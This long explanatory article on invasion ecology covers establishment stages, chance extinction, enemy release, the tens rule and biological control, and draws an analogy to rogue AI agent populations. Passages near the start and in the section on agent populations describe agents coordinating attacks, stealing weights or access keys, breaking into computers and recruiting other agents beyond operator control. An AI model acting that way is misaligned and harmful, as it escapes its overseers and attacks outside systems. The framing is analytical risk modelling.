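# Invasive species and AI agents beyond control: why some introduced populations spread and others die out

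## How introduced populations begin, grow and die out

Invasion ecology studies what happens when people carry a species, on purpose or by accident, to a place it could not have reached without them. Some of these populations spread across continents. Others die out, often before anyone notices them, and much of the research in the field aims to explain the difference. Richardson and colleagues (2026) estimate that nearly 40,000 species have established populations outside their native ranges, but nobody has a matching count of the species that arrived and died out.

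The same question now comes up about AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what decides whether a population of agents pursuing goals their operators did not set stays contained or spreads. They had in mind the recent OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's own systems, used it to share discoveries about security holes, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. Nobody has yet watched such a population grow over many generations, but ecologists have watched thousands of plant and animal populations do so or fail to.

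### Four stages, and what fails at each

Zoologists used to describe an invasion as a series of stages, and botanists as a series of barriers. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged the two. Its stages are transport, introduction, establishment and spread. IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, uses the same four in its glossary entry *invasion stages*.

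Transport takes a species across a geographical barrier such as an ocean, but most species are never transported. Introduction is the species' release or escape into the new place, past a barrier such as a fence, cage or garden wall. Many species never get past this second barrier. Most house plants, for example, live far from their native range but never get outdoors. Other species don't face it at all, such as the marine animals that ships carry by the thousands in ballast water and discharge into foreign harbours.

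At the establishment stage, an introduced population must survive and breed until it can sustain itself without further releases. The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, has failed at this stage in two ways. In Britain, cage birds occasionally escape and soon die. On the island of Tresco, off Cornwall, a small free-flying flock survived and bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave the birds food and shelter. Breeding alone is not enough for establishment, because a population can reproduce every year and still shrink. Blackburn and colleagues count a population as established only if its growth holds up over several generations.

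Spread is the last stage. Individuals have to travel, then survive and breed wherever they land, usually in conditions less and less like those at the point of release. Blackburn and colleagues therefore treat spread as a series of new establishments. Spread can also stall or reverse. *Living on the edge*, by Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, describes "pinned" fronts, where a population stops advancing although the habitat beyond looks suitable, because the few individuals at the edge are too thinly scattered to multiply. Budgerigars in Florida increased, spread quite widely and then declined for reasons that remain unknown.

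Failure at any stage doesn't show that later attempts will fail. Starlings established in New York after earlier releases there had failed. But some introductions fail every time. Biologists in Australia repeatedly released an insect, *Sibinia fastigiata*, to attack an invasive shrub, and it never established, perhaps because the shrub flowers on a different schedule there. A single failed release looks much the same whether the cause is chance or a species poorly suited to the place, and only repeated releases can distinguish the two.

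### Established, invasive and harmful

Soto, Balzani and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, reserve "established" for populations that sustain themselves in the wild and "invasive" for established populations that are spreading or have recently spread. They judge harm separately. Figures for how often species "become invasive" depend on the definition used, because some authors count every species that spreads and others count only pests. An introduced animal can also do harm without founding a population. Blackburn and colleagues cite a single fox that got onto Garden Island in Western Australia and did damage there.

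No single trait or set of traits predicts which species will become invasive, according to Pearson (2024) in *Biological Invasions*, although a few traits such as seed size help explain the success of some groups of plants. Ecologists spent decades looking for the traits of an "ideal weed", but they have mostly stopped and now study traits together with the place a species enters. *A nature-positive future with biological invasions* treats invasiveness as a property of populations rather than species, because harmless populations of an introduced species usually outnumber the harmful ones. The budgerigar fits this view, since it died out at once in Britain, lasted a few years on Tresco and boomed for a time in Florida.

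Pearson notes that some species are present for decades before they become pests. Part of the delay occurs because a population that starts with a handful of individuals is still small after a few years, even if it doubles every year. So a species labeled "established but not invasive" may still be growing in number.

### Births, deaths and luck

A population grows when births outnumber deaths. Arrivals and departures also change its size, but a population that needs arrivals to persist has not established. If each individual produces offspring at an average rate b and dies at a lower average rate d, the expected population size grows exponentially at the rate b minus d.

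Expected size is a poor guide to what will happen to a population of only a few individuals. If the only animal dies before it breeds, the population dies out, however good its prospects were on average. Such accidents cancel out in a population of a million but can wipe out a population of three. Ecologists call this chance variation in births and deaths demographic stochasticity.

Geritz (2011), in *Stochastic Population Models*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, works out how large the danger is. Start with one founder that can reproduce alone, and call the probability that its line eventually dies out x. Something has to happen to it first. With probability d/(b + d) it dies, and the line ends. With probability b/(b + d) it reproduces, and now there are two individuals, whose lines both have to die out for the population to disappear. If the two do not affect each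 other, that happens with probability x². Hence

x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] x²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d/b. When b is no larger than d, the line is certain to die out. When b exceeds d, it dies out with probability d/b. A population with N founders dies out only if all N lines do, so if the lines are independent, the probability that the population dies out is (d/b)^N.

If the birth rate b is 1.1 and the death rate d is 1.0, each individual leaves 1.1 offspring on average, so the population tends to grow. Even so, a single founder's line has only about a 9% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one line survives rises to 61% with ten founders and 99% with fifty.

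The losses come early, with about 86% of the single-founder lines in this example dying out within ten average lifetimes. The surviving lines average about 20 members at that point, while the average over all lines, including those that died out, is only 2.7. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that the species grows much faster than it does, and the populations people find and study are usually ones that survived.

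An introduced population with high birth and death rates is more likely to die out by chance than its net growth rate suggests, because the risk depends on the ratio of births to deaths. Palamara, Carrara and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of demographic stochasticity and parameter uncertainty on predicting the establishment of introduced species*, simulated newcomers whose net growth, before competition, was always 1 per day, while birth and death rates rose together across settings. They ranged from a birth rate of 1.0 with no deaths to a birth rate of 5.5 with a death rate of 4.5. By Geritz's rule, a single founder's line dies out 82% of the time at the highest setting and never at the lowest, although expected growth is the same.

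The same formula covers infections, where a "birth" is a new case and a "death" is a recovery. Geritz uses the example of measles, where each case causes 12 to 18 others among people with no immunity, and finds that one infected person has a 92 to 94% chance of starting an epidemic. When the ratio of births to deaths is that high, chance matters little and a single founder is usually enough.

An introduced population can spread even if it starts from a single female. Zayed, Constantin and Packer (2007), in *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load*, compared the genes of a European bee, *Lasioglossum leucozonium*, from twelve North American populations with those of a French one. The American bees had lost 76% of the variety in the stretches of DNA examined, and the best explanation was that they all descend from one female that had mated once. The bee spread even though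 inbreeding turns about 30% of the eggs that should become females into sterile males. When the researchers simulated the founding, extinction and survival were both likely, but a population that grew through its first two generations had a negligible risk of dying out afterwards. Nobody knows how many other mated females crossed the Atlantic and left no descendants.

### Where the simple rule bends

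If each founder has the same independent chance p of starting a lasting line, N founders succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Field releases can test whether the chances are equal and independent. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014) point out in *Quantifying invasion risk* that some places suit a species better than others. The data and R code published with their paper list 55 releases of a psyllid, a small sap-sucking insect, and show which populations were still there five years later. Working backwards from these results gives the p implied by each release size.

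| Insects released (planned) | Populations established | Implied chance per founder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 4 of 10 | 5% |
| 30 | 6 of 10 | 3% |
| 90 | 8 of 10 | 2% |
| 270 | 5 of 5 | no estimate |

Larger releases succeeded more often, but the increase was much smaller than the rule predicts. If every insect had an independent 11% chance, about 97% of releases of 30 should have succeeded, but only six in ten did. Ten releases of each size is a small sample, though the implied chance per insect falls with each increase in release size. Differences between sites would produce this pattern. Two insects may be enough at a good site (one release of a single insect succeeded), while ninety insects at a bad site die together because they share the same conditions, so their chances are not independent.

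The other simplification is that b and d stay constant as the population grows. Real populations run out of food or space, and any population with a ceiling on its size will eventually die out by chance, though this can take a very long time. In one of Geritz's examples, a habitat has room for only twenty individuals, yet a population at its usual size there lasts on average 66 times as long as an individual lives. *Integrating the underlying structure of stochasticity into community ecology* describes the general pattern, in which the average time to extinction rises exponentially with the number of individuals a habitat can support. "Established" therefore means only that a population has got past the dangerous early period and is not expected to die out by bad luck alone any time soon.

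### What counts as a population of AI agents

A deviant agent population is a set of running AI agents that work against or outside their operators' instructions, and that can gain and lose members. Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems, not machines, stored files or individual requests to a model. If an agent copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) onto another computer, the copy does not count as a member until it is running and can help bring in more members. A controlling agent and the helpers it directs count as one member if they act as one system.

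Existing members can add new ones by starting new instances, for example by using stolen access keys to a commercial model, by breaking into computers and running a freely downloadable model there, or by stealing the weights of a closed model. They can also recruit agents that are already running, as happened in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Recruitment has no close parallel in budgerigars. It allows the population to grow without anyone starting a new program, and the new members need not be copies of old ones.

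Members drop out when they use up their computing budget, lose access to an account or a machine, or when someone detects them and shuts them down. Crawley and Tanaka note that one successful addition does not show that a population can sustain itself, since additions have to outpace losses. The Tresco flock likewise bred but did not last.

Births and deaths thus have workable counterparts among agents, and a small group of agents should be vulnerable to chance extinction, as a small flock is. The comparison needs more care when the agents' survival isn't independent. Fifty agents running on one stolen account are closer to one founder than to fifty, because revoking the account's key removes them all.

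### Three generalisations

Three broad claims about introduced species are well known, and people who reason from ecology to AI could use any of them. The first, enemy release, is that invaders flourish because they left behind the predators, parasites and diseases that held them back at home. The second, the tens rule, is that only about one species in ten passes each stage on the way from import to pest. The third is that propagule pressure, meaning how many individuals people release and how often, largely determines whether a population establishes.

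Each of these explanations has evidence behind it, but they are hard to reconcile. If every introduced population gained a real advantage by leaving its enemies behind, it would be odd for most to fail. If most fail because so few individuals arrive, the low success rate reflects how people have released species in the past, and it gives little reason to expect a large release, or a long series of small ones, to fail.

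## The case that escape from enemies makes invaders

Darwin suggested in 1859 that a species might do well in a new country because it had left its enemies behind. The British ecologist Charles Elton developed the idea into a general account of invasions in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958). In *Foreword to Chapter Six*, written for a new edition of the book, Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) explain that Elton saw the species of any country as constantly checking one another's numbers. He thought that newcomers usually failed because native species or people held them back, and that the successful ones had somehow escaped the checks they lived under at home.

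One of Elton's examples was the eucalyptus, an Australian tree that people planted in California, New Zealand and South Africa. It reached California as seed, and when Elton wrote, no leaf-eating insects damaged it there. It reached New Zealand and South Africa as young trees carrying Australian insects, which plagued the plantations. From 1983, many of the same pests appeared in California too. Simberloff and Ricciardi mention a suspicion that opponents of foreign trees smuggled the insects in.

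The ecologists Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley gave the idea its modern form, the enemy release hypothesis, in 2002. They wrote about plants, but zoologists apply the same argument to animals.

### What has to be true

Escaping enemies can help a species spread only if those enemies limited it at home. If drought or crowding keeps a plant scarce in its native range, moving it away from its insects changes little. *Enemy escape*, a 2017 review, treats control by enemies at home as a core assumption and concludes that enemies hold down many, but not all, species much of the time. Ecologists argued about this for decades, partly because detecting such control takes long records. In one set of records covering 263 moth species, 29% showed signs that something slowed population growth as numbers rose. The share rose to 57% when the researchers dropped records shorter than 20 years. Even the long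 records could not show whether enemies or competition within the species slowed the growth.

The introduced population must also leave behind its specialist enemies, which attack only one species or a few close relatives. It will probably still meet generalists, which attack many species, because they live nearly everywhere.

The hypothesis also requires that enemies in the new place don't replace the ones the species left behind. Local specialists would have to switch to an unfamiliar victim, which Keane and Crawley thought unlikely or at least slow. Local generalists may attack the newcomer, but it still gains if they do more harm to the native species it competes with. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, describe an eight-year field experiment on Canada goldenrod in which plant-eating insects helped the invader because they preferred its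 native competitors. Li and colleagues count this benefit from insects as evidence against the hypothesis, but it fits well with Keane and Crawley's version, in which the newcomer's advantage is relative to its neighbours.

Finally, the newcomer has to turn the relief into population growth. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) wrote the size of the gain, R, as a difference between two sums:

R = Σ (Mₙ × Vₙ) − Σ (Mᵢ × Vᵢ)

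M is the average abundance of a parasite species in the host population, and V is its virulence, or how much it harms the host. The left-hand sum covers every parasite species in the native range (n), and the right-hand sum covers every one in the introduced range (i). Leaving ten mild parasites behind may therefore help an introduced population less than leaving behind one that sterilises its host. Torchin and Mitchell knew of no study that had measured every term.

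Escaping enemies can help even a tiny population a great deal. In the earlier example, with a birth rate b of 1.1 and a death rate d of 1.0, a single founder's line had a 9% chance of surviving. Suppose enemies caused half of all deaths and the founder left every enemy behind. Then d falls to 0.5, and the chance of survival rises to 1 − 0.5/1.1, or 55%. Expected growth, b minus d, rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so a surviving population doubles six times as fast. If enemies caused only a tenth of deaths, d falls to 0.9 and the founder's chance rises to only 18%.

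This arithmetic assumes that nothing else kills the individuals the enemies would have killed. If those individuals starve instead, d barely changes. The gain depends on the share of deaths that would not happen without enemies, which a list of missing enemies doesn't show.

### How a small group of founders loses its parasites

The simplest way to lose a parasite is for none of the founders to carry it. If one animal in ten has a certain worm, a random group of ten founders is free of it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but a group of fifty only 0.5%. Founders may also travel at a stage of life that carries few parasites, as eucalyptus did when it travelled as seed.

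Other parasites make the journey and then die out. Many worms need two or more host species to complete their life cycle, such as a snail and then a bird, and the new place may lack one of them. Torchin and Mitchell cite an estimate that parasites passing directly from host to host may be about ten times as likely to establish as those with complex life cycles. Even a directly transmitted parasite can die out if the founding population is small and scattered, because hosts may not meet often enough for it to infect a new one before the old one dies.

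MacLeod, Paterson and colleagues (2010), in *Parasites lost*, separated these causes using birds that settlers released in New Zealand. They knew how many of each species were released, and they had counts of chewing lice from the same species elsewhere. The counts came from the notebooks of Richard Meinertzhagen, a collector known for fraudulent records of rare birds, so the researchers used only fairly common species and checked his identifications against specimens where they could. For each bird species, they drew a random group as large as the one released, noted which lice it carried, and repeated this 1,000 times.

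Chance absence was rare among louse species whose hosts established in New Zealand. At most 5% would have been missing from the founding birds, while roughly 40% were present but failed to persist, on the voyage or afterwards. Lice need only one host species, so the absence of a second host can't explain these losses. In the data from Britain and Ireland, lice persisted more often when people had released more birds, as expected if small populations interrupt transmission. Many of these releases were large, including 785 blackbirds and 701 starlings, and chance absence would matter much more if only ten birds were released.

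*Parasites as Drivers and Passengers of Human-Mediated Biological Invasions* points out that larger introductions establish more often than smaller ones. The disadvantages of being a small group therefore seem to outweigh any benefit the group gets from arriving with fewer parasites.

### Counting the missing enemies

Two counts published in 2003 did much to popularize the hypothesis. In one, Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the diseases recorded in Europe and in the United States on 473 plant species that people had carried from Europe to the United States. Torchin and Mitchell later broke the results down.

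| Plants and type of disease | Average number of diseases at home | Share left behind | Net reduction after gaining new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 non-crop plants: rust, smut and mildew fungi | 3.1 | 98% | 90% |
| 72 crops: the same fungi | 6.1 | 85% | 64% |
| All 473 plants: viruses | 0.49 | 45% | 24% |

The plants left most of their fungi behind and picked up few new ones. They kept more of their viruses, perhaps because viruses tend to infect a wider range of hosts. Harmful weeds that had lost a larger share of their diseases appeared more widely on American lists of damaging plants, as the hypothesis predicts. But this correlation can have other causes.

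Mark Torchin and colleagues made a similar count for the parasites of 26 animal species, including molluscs, crustaceans, fishes, birds and mammals. According to a news release from the University of California, Santa Barbara, an average species had 16 kinds of parasite at home, brought fewer than three of them to a new region and picked up about four local kinds there. Introduced populations therefore had fewer than half as many kinds as native ones. The share of animals infected was also less than half that in native populations, mainly because whole parasite species were missing. The black rat kept 38% of its parasites, more than most species did, and Torchin and Mitchell suggest that repeated arrivals of rats gave the parasites more chances to follow.

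Counts like these can overstate the loss. Scientists have often studied a species longer in its native range and so have found more of its enemies there. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, add that founders usually come from one part of that range, where only some of the recorded enemies live. For example, a plant from southern England can't lose a fungus that occurs only in Greece. Mitchell and Power, however, allowed for the size of each plant's range and still found fewer diseases in America. The animal count averaged parasite numbers across areas instead of adding them up, which removes part of the problem.

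A count of enemy species can also miss a real loss of enemies. Bladder campion, a European wildflower, has the same smut fungus on both sides of the Atlantic, so a list of its diseases shows no escape. But one researcher's survey found the fungus in 36% of native populations and only 8% of introduced ones.

The advantage shrinks with time, at least for plant diseases. In *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*, Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues studied 124 European plants in North America. Plants that arrived 400 years ago had six times as many diseases as those that arrived 40 years ago.

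### Seven times the damage

Fewer kinds of enemy may not mean less harm, since one beetle species can strip a plant as bare as ten can. Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, measured the damage directly. They chose 16 herbaceous plants native to Europe and widespread in southeastern Australia, excluding any that Australians were already trying to control with imported enemies. Xirocostas visited five sites in Europe and seven in Australia during the growing seasons of 2019. At each site she aimed for ten leaves on each of at least twelve plants per species, picked the plants by random compass bearings, and estimated by eye how much of each leaf animals had eaten or damaged. When she checked a sample of her estimates by computer, they were within 1% of the measured values.

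Across the 11,600 leaves examined, the plants had 6.55 times as much damage in their native Europe as in Australia. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 3 to 14 times, but all 16 species had more damage in Europe, and for half of them the difference was statistically significant individually.

The researchers also tried to predict which plants would escape their enemies most. None of time since arrival, size of the Australian range, climate or elevation explained the differences. The finding on time since arrival doesn't contradict the build-up of plant diseases over centuries, because 16 species is a small sample for detecting a trend and the study measured leaf damage rather than listing diseases.

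This is about as good as evidence for enemy loss gets, because the same observer used the same method on the same species on two continents. It is weaker evidence for enemy release, because nobody measured whether the less damaged plants survived better or produced more seed. All 16 species had less damage in Australia, but only six are on the Weeds Australia list of invasive plants. The sample also could not include plants that reached Australia and died out, so the comparison can't show whether escape from enemies distinguishes the plants that survived from those that didn't.

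### Taking the enemies away

The nodding thistle is a European plant that has invaded the Americas and Oceania. *Enemy escape* reports that when researchers removed the insects that eat its seeds, its population growth in the native range rose more than 2.5-fold. This directly supports the assumption that enemies limit the species at home.

A better design removes enemies both in a species' native range and where it is invasive. If the hypothesis is right, removal should help the species in its native range and do little where it is invasive, because the important enemies are already absent there. Researchers tested this by keeping fungi and leaf-eating insects off the shrub soapbush in Costa Rica, where it is native, and in Hawaii, where it is invasive. The treatment improved growth and survival only in the shaded forest of Costa Rica. Torchin and Mitchell note that this may explain why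 soapbush is confined to open ground in its native range but invades both open ground and forest in Hawaii.

Cheatgrass, an Asian grass that has overrun much of the American West, shows the same pattern with a different kind of enemy. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which seed-eating rodents cut the number of seedlings by nearly 60% in western Asia but had no such effect in the Great Basin Desert. The rodents are generalists, so plants can benefit from escaping generalist enemies as well as the specialists that Keane and Crawley emphasised.

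Soil diseases can produce a similar difference. Black cherry, an American tree, is invasive in Europe. In tests described in *Impotent pathogens and invasive success*, root-rotting microbes from soil around American trees killed at least 64% more seedlings than microbes of the same genus from Europe. The tree still had enemies in European soil, but they did less harm. Differences in virulence, the V in Torchin and Mitchell's formula, may matter as much as the number of enemy species lost.

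### Prickly pear and the cactus moth

If an invader is abundant because its enemies are absent, importing an enemy should reduce its numbers. Classical biological control is based on this reasoning, and its most famous case is the prickly pear in Australia.

Settlers in Australia planted several species of prickly pear, an American cactus, and from 1839 they carried one of them, *Opuntia stricta*, inland as a hedge plant. Farmers also fed prickly pear to cattle in droughts, which helped it spread. It covered about 4 million hectares of Queensland by 1900. By the mid-1920s it had spread across 24.3 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales, an area about the size of the United Kingdom, according to the National Museum of Australia's *prickly pear eradication*. Slashing and burning did not stop it. Arsenic-based poisons worked but were dangerous to use.

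According to the Queensland Government's *prickly pear story*, a travelling commission began searching abroad for living enemies of the cactus in 1912. Its members brought back cactus moth larvae by 1914, but the larvae died before maturity. A second import in 1925 succeeded. The moth's caterpillars (*Cactoblastis cactorum*) tunnel into the cactus and open wounds that rot. Within four years, more than 200 workers had pinned almost two billion egg sticks, each holding 50 to 100 eggs, to the plants. By 1933 the moth had cleared an estimated 80% of the infested land in Queensland and 50 to 60% in New South Wales.

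The collapse is strong evidence that the plant's abundance depended on having no effective enemy, since the soil and climate that had suited it in 1925 were still there in 1933. An enemy could reverse the invasion even after it had become enormous. A cochineal insect that sucks the plant's sap also contributed. It had arrived before the moth, and in 1929 the Prickly Pear Commission estimated that it had achieved 50% control of prickly pear.

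The case is weaker evidence about what had limited the cactus at home. The moth comes from South America, whereas *Opuntia stricta* is native mainly to the area around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, where the moth did not live until people introduced it. The moth attacked the cactus's relatives but was a new enemy for the cactus itself, so its success in Australia can't show that the cactus's original enemies had kept it scarce.

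The moth may also have benefited from escaping its own enemies. It had few in Australia, but in South Africa baboons, rodents and insects ate it, and it did less damage to prickly pears there even though the authorities released some 580 million egg sticks. The Australian result is also not typical. Colautti and colleagues estimate that roughly 40 to 80% of biological control agents fail to control their target, despite careful selection. Some of those agents may have been the wrong enemy or have died out after release, so a failure is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than a success is for it.

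### Growth instead of defence

Escape from enemies might also change the species itself. Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold proposed in 1995 that invasive plants evolve to put fewer resources into defence and more into growth, an idea ecologists call the evolution of increased competitive ability. Making thorns, tough leaves and toxins takes energy and nutrients. A plant that makes less of them gets eaten in its native range, but where its main enemies are absent, it grows larger and leaves more seed than its well-defended neighbours. After enough generations, most of the population has weaker defences and grows faster.

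Colautti and colleagues distinguish the resources a plant saves by making fewer defences from the direct relief of being attacked less. Direct relief begins on arrival. The saving can begin within a plant's lifetime if the plant makes fewer defences when nothing attacks it, but the part of the saving that comes from evolution takes generations.

This distinction raises a problem for the hypothesis, because specialists may do little harm at home. The plants they attack share a long history with them and have often evolved good defences. A plant that leaves its specialists behind therefore gains mainly the resources it no longer needs for defence. However many enemies it has lost, it gains little if those defences took few resources or if insects in the new place force it to keep them.

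To test for evolution, researchers can collect seed from both ranges and grow the plants side by side in one garden. Plants from the invaded range should grow larger and suffer more when the old enemies attack them. Such tests had given conflicting results by 2004, when Colautti and colleagues cited two studies that supported the idea and two that did not. Researchers who test each trait separately might miss small gains in several traits. A positive result can also mislead, because an introduced population may differ from the average at home only because of which founders happened to arrive. The North American bees that descend from a single female are an extreme example.

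Li and colleagues more recently compared 47 pairs of invasive and native plants in China. They report that the invaders had less leaf damage and weaker structural defences, as the hypothesis predicts. But these were different species, and the invaders may have been fast-growing and lightly defended before they were introduced. To show that defences declined after introduction, researchers would have to compare the invaders with plants of the same species in the native range.

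## The case that most introductions fail

Elton expected most newcomers to fail but did not say what share. Mark Williamson, a biologist at the University of York, and Alastair Fitter gave an estimate in *The varying success of invaders* (1996), which sets out what ecologists call the tens rule. About one in ten of the species that people import into a country appear in the wild there, about one in ten of those become established, and about one in ten of the established species become pests.

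The "ten" is a rough figure. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, explain that Williamson suggested a range of 5 to 20% for each step, based partly on the statistical uncertainty in the counts. At 10% per step, 1,000 imported species should give about 100 in the wild, ten established and one pest, but the uncertainty also multiplies with each step.

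| What we know about a species | Chance that it becomes a pest, at 10% per step | At 5% per step | At 20% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has imported it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 125 |
| It has appeared in the wild | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 25 |
| It has established | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |

For imported species, the highest estimate is 64 times the lowest, so the rule gives only the rough scale of the risk. It is also easy to misquote. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) cites Williamson's work for an estimate that 1% of established plants become harmful. Under the rule, 10% of established plants become harmful, and 1% is the figure for plants that have appeared in the wild.

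The evidence behind the rule was narrow. According to Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, the original analysis focused on small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. The number ten did not come from a theory either. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Invasion Biology*, write that it simply expressed the idea that most introduced species fail and have no significant impact.

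British plants still fit the last step. GB-NNSIP's *NNSIP Scorecard 2020* (2020), a summary of the British register of non-native species, lists 1,513 established non-native plants and classes 113 of them (7.5%) as harmful to wildlife or people. Animals don't fit, since the register classes 188 of 498 as harmful. Later counts for many other groups are also well above one in ten.

The share of established species that count as pests depends partly on the definition of a pest. Across all groups, the register classes 15% of established species as harmful. JNCC's *Pressure from invasive species*, an official British indicator, counts only species that harm native wildlife, which gives 195 of 2,074, or 9%.

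### The first exceptions

Williamson and Fitter knew that some groups did much better than one in ten. Their exceptions were food crops in Britain, insects released to control pests, birds in Hawaii and mammals on islands.

Crops and biological control insects have an advantage because people choose them for their ability to live in the new place. Farmers also sow crops over large areas every year, which gives the seeds many chances to escape.

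The usual explanation for the birds and mammals, that islands have fewer native competitors and predators than continents, is less secure. Jeschke and colleagues reviewed 371 published tests of six ideas about invasions, and the claim that islands are easier to invade was among the three with weaker support. Only nine of the tests addressed it. The Hawaiian birds may not be much of an exception, since *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012) found that missing records of failed introductions had inflated the success rate.

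### Why failure is the normal result

The simplest reason for failure is that the species can't live in the new place. A tropical house plant dumped in a Scottish wood dies in its first winter, and so would a thousand more. Jeschke and Pyšek compare Liechtenstein with the much larger United States, where a species is far more likely to find a suitable climate and food somewhere. A success rate of one in ten therefore can't hold for both countries.

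Most animals also need a mate. If each founder is equally likely to be male or female, the chance that all of them are the same sex is 50% with two founders, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. The males and females still have to find each other, which is hard for a few moths scattered across a forest. Some founders avoid the problem, including plants that fertilise themselves and females that mated before the journey, like the one that founded the North American bee population.

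Even in a good place, a small population can die out through bad luck, as most of the single-founder lines in the earlier example did. Releasing more individuals makes extinction from bad luck or a shortage of mates less likely.

The species already present can also stop a newcomer by eating it, infecting it or taking its food. Ecologists call this biotic resistance. A mouse that has left its old parasites behind still has to avoid the local cats. Elton thought that places with many native species resist newcomers better, but Jeschke and colleagues found less support for this than for enemy release. Most of the tests compared places with more and fewer native species, so they are a poor guide to how many newcomers die out because of the natives. That number could be large in both kinds of place.

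Sometimes an introduced species fails because another species it depends on is missing. Most kinds of fig tree rely on their own species of wasp for pollination. Without that wasp, a fig can grow in a foreign park for decades and never produce a fertile seed. Other plants need particular fungi on their roots.

Most introductions can fail even if none of these obstacles is severe. Suppose a species has a 63% chance of getting past each of the five: climate, mates, luck, native species and missing partners. If the chances are independent, it gets past all five only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵). The 63% is an invented figure that happens to give one in ten, and real obstacles are not independent, since a population that barely tolerates the climate is also smaller and more exposed to bad luck. Still, a species that would probably survive each danger on its own can be very likely to die out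 when it faces all of them.

### Releases where somebody recorded the failures

Accidental introductions that fail, such as a stowaway beetle dying on a dock, usually go unrecorded. Biological control has much better records, because researchers deliberately release a chosen species and usually report what happened. Two large collections of these records are BIOCAT, a database of insects released to control other insects, and a world catalogue, analysed by Schwarzländer and colleagues, of insects, mites, fungi and worms released to control weeds.

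| | Against insect pests, to 2010 | Against weeds, to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 6,158 | 1,555 |
| Established | 2,007 (33%) | 982 (63%) |
| Largely or completely controlled the target | 620 (10%) | 225 (14%) |

For weeds, the last row counts releases that greatly reduced or eliminated the need for other control methods. Including releases with a smaller or patchier effect raises the total to 503, about a third of all releases.

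Most of the introductions against insect pests therefore left no known lasting population, and nine in ten did not bring the pest under control. But the rates of establishment and control are far above those the tens rule would predict. If one release in ten established and one in ten of those had a large effect, only 1% would control their target. The actual shares are ten to fourteen times as high, though the comparison is inexact because the tens rule is about introduced species becoming pests rather than controlling them.

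Differences in record-keeping probably explain part of the gap between 33% and 63%. BIOCAT's establishment rate counts only permanent populations, so a release with an unknown outcome lowers it as much as a failure does. In projects against leaf-mining flies, for example, the outcome is unknown for about 30% of the agents. Researchers who worked on weeds supplied much of the information for the weed catalogue themselves, so its records are probably more complete. Biology may also contribute, since agents can find a weed that covers a hillside more easily than they can find scattered insects.

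Other errors push the figures up. Researchers are probably more likely to publish successes than failures, and an early report of spectacular control may not hold up after a few more years. But Seehausen and colleagues (2021) think BIOCAT's 10% understates what biological control can achieve, because it includes many badly designed programmes.

A "release" in these records can also be a very large effort. The weed catalogue counts repeated releases of the same agent in a country as one if they came from the same source, targeted the same weed and happened within five years of each other. By that rule, Australia's four-year campaign to spread the cactus moth could count as a single release for each species of prickly pear it targeted. The 63% is therefore the success rate of whole campaigns, and the success rate for one box of insects at one site may be much lower.

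The tens rule, however, counts species, and a species counts as a success if it establishes in at least one place. Of the 468 species released against weeds, 332 (71%) did so, seven times the share that the rule predicts for this step.

### Why a chosen release should do better than an accident

People who release a biological control agent remove many of the usual obstacles in advance. They can choose a species from a similar climate, and its food is already plentiful because the target is a pest. They can breed healthy animals, release males and females together in the right season, and try again if the first attempt fails. They can quarantine the animals and remove their parasites, so the agent arrives without some of its natural enemies.

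The history of the field suggests that this care makes a difference. In the 1950s and 1960s, many practitioners released almost any natural enemy that had a remote chance of working, often with little study of what it ate or needed. Few of these introductions controlled the pest. From the 1970s, researchers studied natural enemies more closely before releasing them, and the success rate rose. By the 1990s, more than half of new introductions against insect pests established. Among releases against weeds, 37.5% established before 1900 and between 54 and 77% did in later periods. Better reporting, rearing and transport could account for part of the rise, but it is also what we would expect if choosing the right species matters.

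Experts who release a species to control insect pests choose the species and plan the release, but they still fail about two times in three. An accidental escape gets none of this help, so it should fail more often. This is probably the best argument for expecting failure, because it rests on thousands of attempts for which people recorded the failures.

Biological control releases are an imperfect guide to accidental introductions. Control agents are usually specialists, since an insect that eats many things might attack crops or native species, and a specialist starves if its one host is scarce. The rats and cockroaches that travel on ships eat almost anything and already live around people, so an accident can bring in a hardier animal than an expert would risk releasing. Many accidental travellers also have to survive a long voyage without anyone feeding them, so some of the weaker ones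 die before they arrive.

The expectation that most introductions fail has had practical uses. Williamson applied the tens rule to genetically modified organisms in 1993, when researchers were debating what would happen if such organisms escaped. Economists weighing the costs and benefits of border controls need a figure for how many arriving species get through each stage, and their results are sensitive to that figure. In Britain, the GB Non-native Species Secretariat tells the public that most introduced species will not spread into the wild, and that those that do are unlikely to become widespread or have a noticeable impact.

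The argument applies to a species about which we know nothing except that it has escaped. A species that has caused trouble in three similar countries is riskier than average, and one that has already bred in the wild for several generations has passed the stage at which most are supposed to fail. People who accept the tens rule expect an escaped species picked at random to fail, because they put its chance of establishing at one in ten and its chance of becoming a pest at one in a hundred.

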